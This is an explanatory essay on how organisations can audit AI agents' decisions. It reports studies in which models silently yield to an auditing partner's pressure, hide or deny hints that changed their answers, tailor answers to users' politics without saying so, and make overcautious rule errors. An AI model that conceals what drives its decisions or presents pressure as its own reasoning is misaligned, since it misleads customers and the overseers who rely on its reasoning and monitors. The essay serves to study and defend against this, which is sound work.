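An organisation can audit an agent without examining its reasons for any single decision. For example, if a shop's staff recheck a random sample of the refund requests an agent refused and find that 3% of the refusals were wrong, the shop knows roughly how reliable the agent's refusals are. It can audit the agent's confidence in the same way, using a calibration curve.

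The overall error rate doesn't tell the customer with the headphones whether her refusal was a mistake. It can also be misleading about cases like hers. Suppose that of 1,000 refusals, 900 went to people who had changed their minds, and nine of those were mistakes. The other 100 went to people who had reported a fault, and 21 of those were mistakes. The error rate is 3% overall but 21% for reported faults. The shop can discover this by splitting the sample by type of complaint, but only if someone already suspects that the type matters.

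### Evidence that supports a decision whatever caused it

A reviewer can often judge a decision without knowing what produced it. For example, if the record of a refused refund shows that the agent applied the wrong rule, the refusal was unjustified even if nobody learns why the model chose that rule.

Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, describe a decision-support system for cancer treatment in which an agent analyses images, searches databases and ties each step to a named source. A doctor can check the steps against their sources instead of reconstructing the model's full reasoning, which is usually too long for a person to review. The doctor does have to open the sources, because according to Lotz and Wenzel, roughly a quarter to a half of the citations from current models with web search name a real source on the right topic that doesn't support the claim.

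This kind of review works best when the evidence leaves only one acceptable decision. If several would be acceptable, a factor missing from the record can determine which one the agent makes. Suppose the refund agent also trusts badly spelled messages less. When it rightly refuses a late return, the spelling makes no difference and a reviewer finds nothing wrong. But when the customer and the shop disagree about a fault, the spelling may decide the outcome.

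### A reviewer's opinion in the agent's own words

In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Richard Zhe Wang (2026) found an influence of this kind in simulated financial audits. Language models without tools played an auditor estimating one of a client's accounts. In one case, the client had set aside $850,000 for bills that its customers might never pay, while the audit team expected $1.9 to $2.0 million.

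The model gave its estimate with a rationale of one or two sentences, then received a message saying that someone considered the estimate too high or too low. The message contained no argument or new evidence. Wang sent 9,050 follow-up messages across 12 model settings, including a neutral request to confirm or revise the estimate as a control. The table shows how often five of the models changed their estimates. In the table, the partner is the senior auditor in charge, and the client's objection comes from its chief financial officer.

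| Model | Neutral request | Partner: too high | Partner: too low | Client: too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 17% | 94% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 11% | 44% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8% | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning off | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

When a model revised its estimate, its rationale usually derived the new figure from the case documents, and only a minority of rationales mentioned the challenger. The model therefore presented the challenger's view as its own reasoning.

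Some models moved their estimates in whichever direction the partner wanted. The challenge may sometimes have prompted a second look that produced a better figure, but that can't explain movement in both directions. Sonnet lowered its estimate by an average of 20% of the gap between the client's figure and the audit team's when the partner called it too high, and raised it by 30% of the gap when the partner called it too low. In the unpaid bills case, the gap is $1.1 million, so Sonnet would give two figures about $550,000 apart from the same documents.

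The two-sentence limit is unlikely to be the only reason the rationales left out the partner. Some messages also hinted at a promotion or a job with the client, and the GPT-6 and Claude models mentioned these hints in 88% to 100% of rationales of the same length.

Wang recommends keeping the whole exchange instead of only the final rationale. A reviewer could then see that the partner's message came between the two estimates, even if the rationale omits it. Wang also suggests instructing agents to treat a challenge without evidence as a request for evidence, but didn't test this.

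### How often written reasoning omits an influence

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces doubts about the faithfulness of this reasoning to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. In 2025, Anthropic tested two newer reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

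Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, whose parameters are available for download, on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influencing the model if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times.

Two automatic methods then checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The first counted any characteristic keyword, such as a mention of the professor, as an acknowledgement, and three models judged the remaining cases. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

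| Hint | Acknowledged, keyword method | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer earlier | 69% | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 97% | 54% |
| Data tags on the question contain this answer | 60% | 70% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 81% | 78% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 88% | 79% |
| All five | 83% | 70% |

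The methods' results differ most for the professor hint, probably because a model can mention the professor's opinion and then defend the answer on other grounds. With Claude as the judge, individual models' acknowledgment rates ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of active parameters hardly predicted a model's rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young attributes this to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible changes to the model.

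These rates therefore depend heavily on the test. Each model also answered each question without a hint only once, so some answers may have changed by chance rather than because of the hint, which would make the reasoning look less faithful than it was.

A customer usually sees only the final answer. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, though a short answer to a multiple-choice question may leave out most of the reasoning anyway. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases that brevity would not explain, in which reasoning models denied seeing any hint while using one.

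### Influences that arrive through tools

Agents get much of their information from tools, and they are less open in their reasoning about influences that arrive this way. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the model receives information indicating whether the user is liberal or conservative. This information appears with identical wording in either the user's message or a tool result. It can be a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer them.

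Let F be the share of answers that follow the user's preference, and V the share of those answers whose reasoning states the decision to do so. The share that follows the preference silently is

F × (1 − V)

If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those state the decision, the silent share is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the information came from a tool, and also when they had to infer the preference. They left it unstated 3 to 21 percentage points more often with tool results than with user messages. Gema and colleagues counted only scenarios in which the model took no firm position without the information, but some answers may still have matched the preference by chance.

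Telling models to name the source of every relevant piece of information didn't reliably help. In seven models, it narrowed the gap between how often they silently followed preferences in the user's message and how often they silently followed those in the tool result. It widened the gap in four others. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models silently followed preferences in the user's message more often.

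The researchers also asked GPT-5.6-Luna to read the transcripts and rate how far each model had tailored its answer. Its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.73. Including the models' reasoning raised the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference was in the user's message, but had no detectable effect when the preference came from a tool. For a weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, including the reasoning raised the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03 in both cases.

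All the models in these tests were open-weight, but OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

### Changing a fact to see whether the decision changes

In these studies, the researchers could identify the influence because they had added it themselves and compared answers with and without it. A reviewer can test a stated reason in a similar way, by applying counterfactual replay to the evidence instead of the action. If the refund agent cites the delivery date, the reviewer can change the date from 41 days ago to 20, keep everything else the same, and rerun the agent. If the agent refuses in 28 of 30 runs with the original date and in two of 30 with the new one, the date clearly influences its decision.

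Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used this method on mistakes whose causes nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a script in which the call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but it gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. An investigating model tested whether the parameter names "max" and "min" had caused the error by renaming them "a" and "b". The error then appeared in only one of 30 responses. A full investigation of five to 15 such experiments cost about $1 to $2. Testing a long agent run would cost more.

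Running each version repeatedly matters because a model can give different outputs and explanations for the same input (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026). Even with 30 runs per version, the standard error of the difference between versions can be as large as 0.13, so the test reliably detects only large effects.

Karvonen and colleagues tried to read a model's reasons from its internal state, using three tools that describe activations in words or as lists of features. None of the tools helped another model predict which changes to a prompt would alter the first model's behaviour. The descriptions usually covered both the changed detail and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. For one tool, the descriptions explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

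Another option is to ask the model what would change its decision and then make that change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at naming such changes. Prompting the models with rationales made their proposed edits smaller and closer to human explanations but less likely to change the decision, so an explanation can become more convincing while becoming less faithful.

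### Redundant reasons and unlisted influences

Changing one fact at a time can mislead in the same way as replaying one decision at a time. Suppose the headphones also came from a clearance sale that didn't allow returns, and either the sale or the late return is enough for the agent to refuse. The agent still refuses if the reviewer changes only the date or removes only the sale, so each reason appears irrelevant until the reviewer changes both.

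A stated reason can also pass the test but leave out something important. Suppose the agent refuses a refund only when the return is late and the customer's message is badly spelled, but it gives only the late return as its reason. If the return date is changed to a recent one, the agent pays, so the stated reason passes the test. But the agent would also have paid a customer whose return was just as late but whose spelling was better. Testing only the reasons the agent listed won't reveal this, because someone has to suspect that spelling matters before they can test it.

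In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents were influenced by information they had no authority to use. They built 450 tasks in which an agent had to choose its next action, and added a statement that either supported or contradicted the correct choice. They varied only the label that marked the statement's source as trusted or untrusted.

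Across five open-weight models, marking a statement as untrusted changed the model's choice of tool or settings in 5.4% of comparisons when the statement contradicted the correct choice and in 1.7% when the statement supported it. In the contradicting cases, the label turned 4.0% of choices from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong. But the models didn't fully ignore untrusted statements. Their error rate was 9.5% with an untrusted contradicting statement and 6.7% with no added statement.

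A correct action can hide such an influence. In one task, the user had authorised two bags, but an old preference in the agent's context specified four. Qwen3-4B booked two. When the researchers removed the user's authorisation, it booked four, and when they also removed the old preference, it booked two again. An ordinary test would remove only the old preference from the full task. The agent would probably still have booked two bags, so the test would have missed the influence. In use, the influence might appear only when a failed lookup leaves the agent without the authorised information.

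This pattern appeared in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons. Liao and colleagues deliberately filled the tasks with conflicting information, so the figure doesn't measure how common the problem is in everyday use.

### People also misreport their reasons

A shop assistant who refused a refund because the customer was rude might sincerely cite the purchase date as the reason. People still audit human decisions, mostly by checking files and procedures, as English courts do when they review decisions by public officials. If an audit required stated reasons to match the ones that produced the decision, few human decisions would pass either. This is a good argument against the premise that an auditor needs the reasons that produced a decision, but it doesn't make an agent's stated reasons more reliable.

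The comparison also has limits. A model's dislike of rude messages can affect customers at every shop that uses it, not just those served by one human assistant. But testers can show a model the same case 30 times with one fact changed and no memory of the earlier attempts, which they can't do with a person.

Safeguards designed for people may also address the wrong weakness in LLM agents. In the audit experiment, the GPT-6 models, Opus and Sonnet never lowered an estimate because the client called it too high, but they often raised one at the partner's request. Wang cites studies in which human auditors gave in to clients within limits, but the experiment had no human participants.

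### Reasons that a program can check

An auditor can check some stated reasons without knowing what happened inside the model. 41 days is more than 30, so if the delivery date comes from the carrier and no other rule applies, the refusal is justified whatever caused it. Deciding whether a message describes a genuine fault requires judgment, and an unstated influence can do more harm there.

Models sometimes misapply a rule even when it is clear. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Yufeng Wang, 2026) studied agents in a poker simulator with a correct reference action for every decision. In about a third of the interpretable errors by Anthropic's Haiku model, the agent estimated its inputs correctly but reached a conclusion that contradicted the rule it had just restated. Nearly all of these errors were too cautious. Telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors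 from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. An auditor can find such contradictions by applying the stated rule to the stated inputs.

Someone still has to decide which rules a program can check. A shop can sort the rules in its own refund policy once, but a bank's agent may face thousands of rules written by regulators. Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check whether the firm met the deadline, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgment.

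Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether models can distinguish conditions that a fixed check can settle from those that need judgment. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B sorted 832 conditions into these two groups. On clear cases, agreement between the models was 0.92 to 0.99, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and guidance for US brokers, it fell to between 0.20 and 0.50.

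On the regulatory texts, Llama wrongly classed 37% of the judgment conditions as checkable. GPT-4o did so for only 1%, but it sent 74% of the checkable conditions to a judge. On the rules of a working credit agent, all four models wrongly classed many judgment conditions as checkable, from 29% for Opus to 71% for GPT-4o. This error is more dangerous than the reverse, because a program then approves the action and no person looks at it.

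Requiring all four models to agree didn't solve the problem. They unanimously classed 41 of the credit agent's 73 conditions as checkable, but seven of these needed judgment. Rhodes then tried a stricter test, which required a working program that reads only data the agent can't write. If the agent fills in a field such as "customer_consent_logged", a program that reads it only confirms the agent's own claim. The stricter test admitted 20 conditions, three of them wrongly, which is about the same error rate and left more conditions for a judge. A program can also check too little. In one case, it tested only one of a rule's three requirements.

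The error rates for the credit agent are rough because only 24 of its conditions needed judgment. The four models are also fairly old, but a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added did worse, classifying 92% of the judgment conditions as checkable. Until models get better at telling the two kinds of condition apart, a person should sort the rules before the agent starts work.
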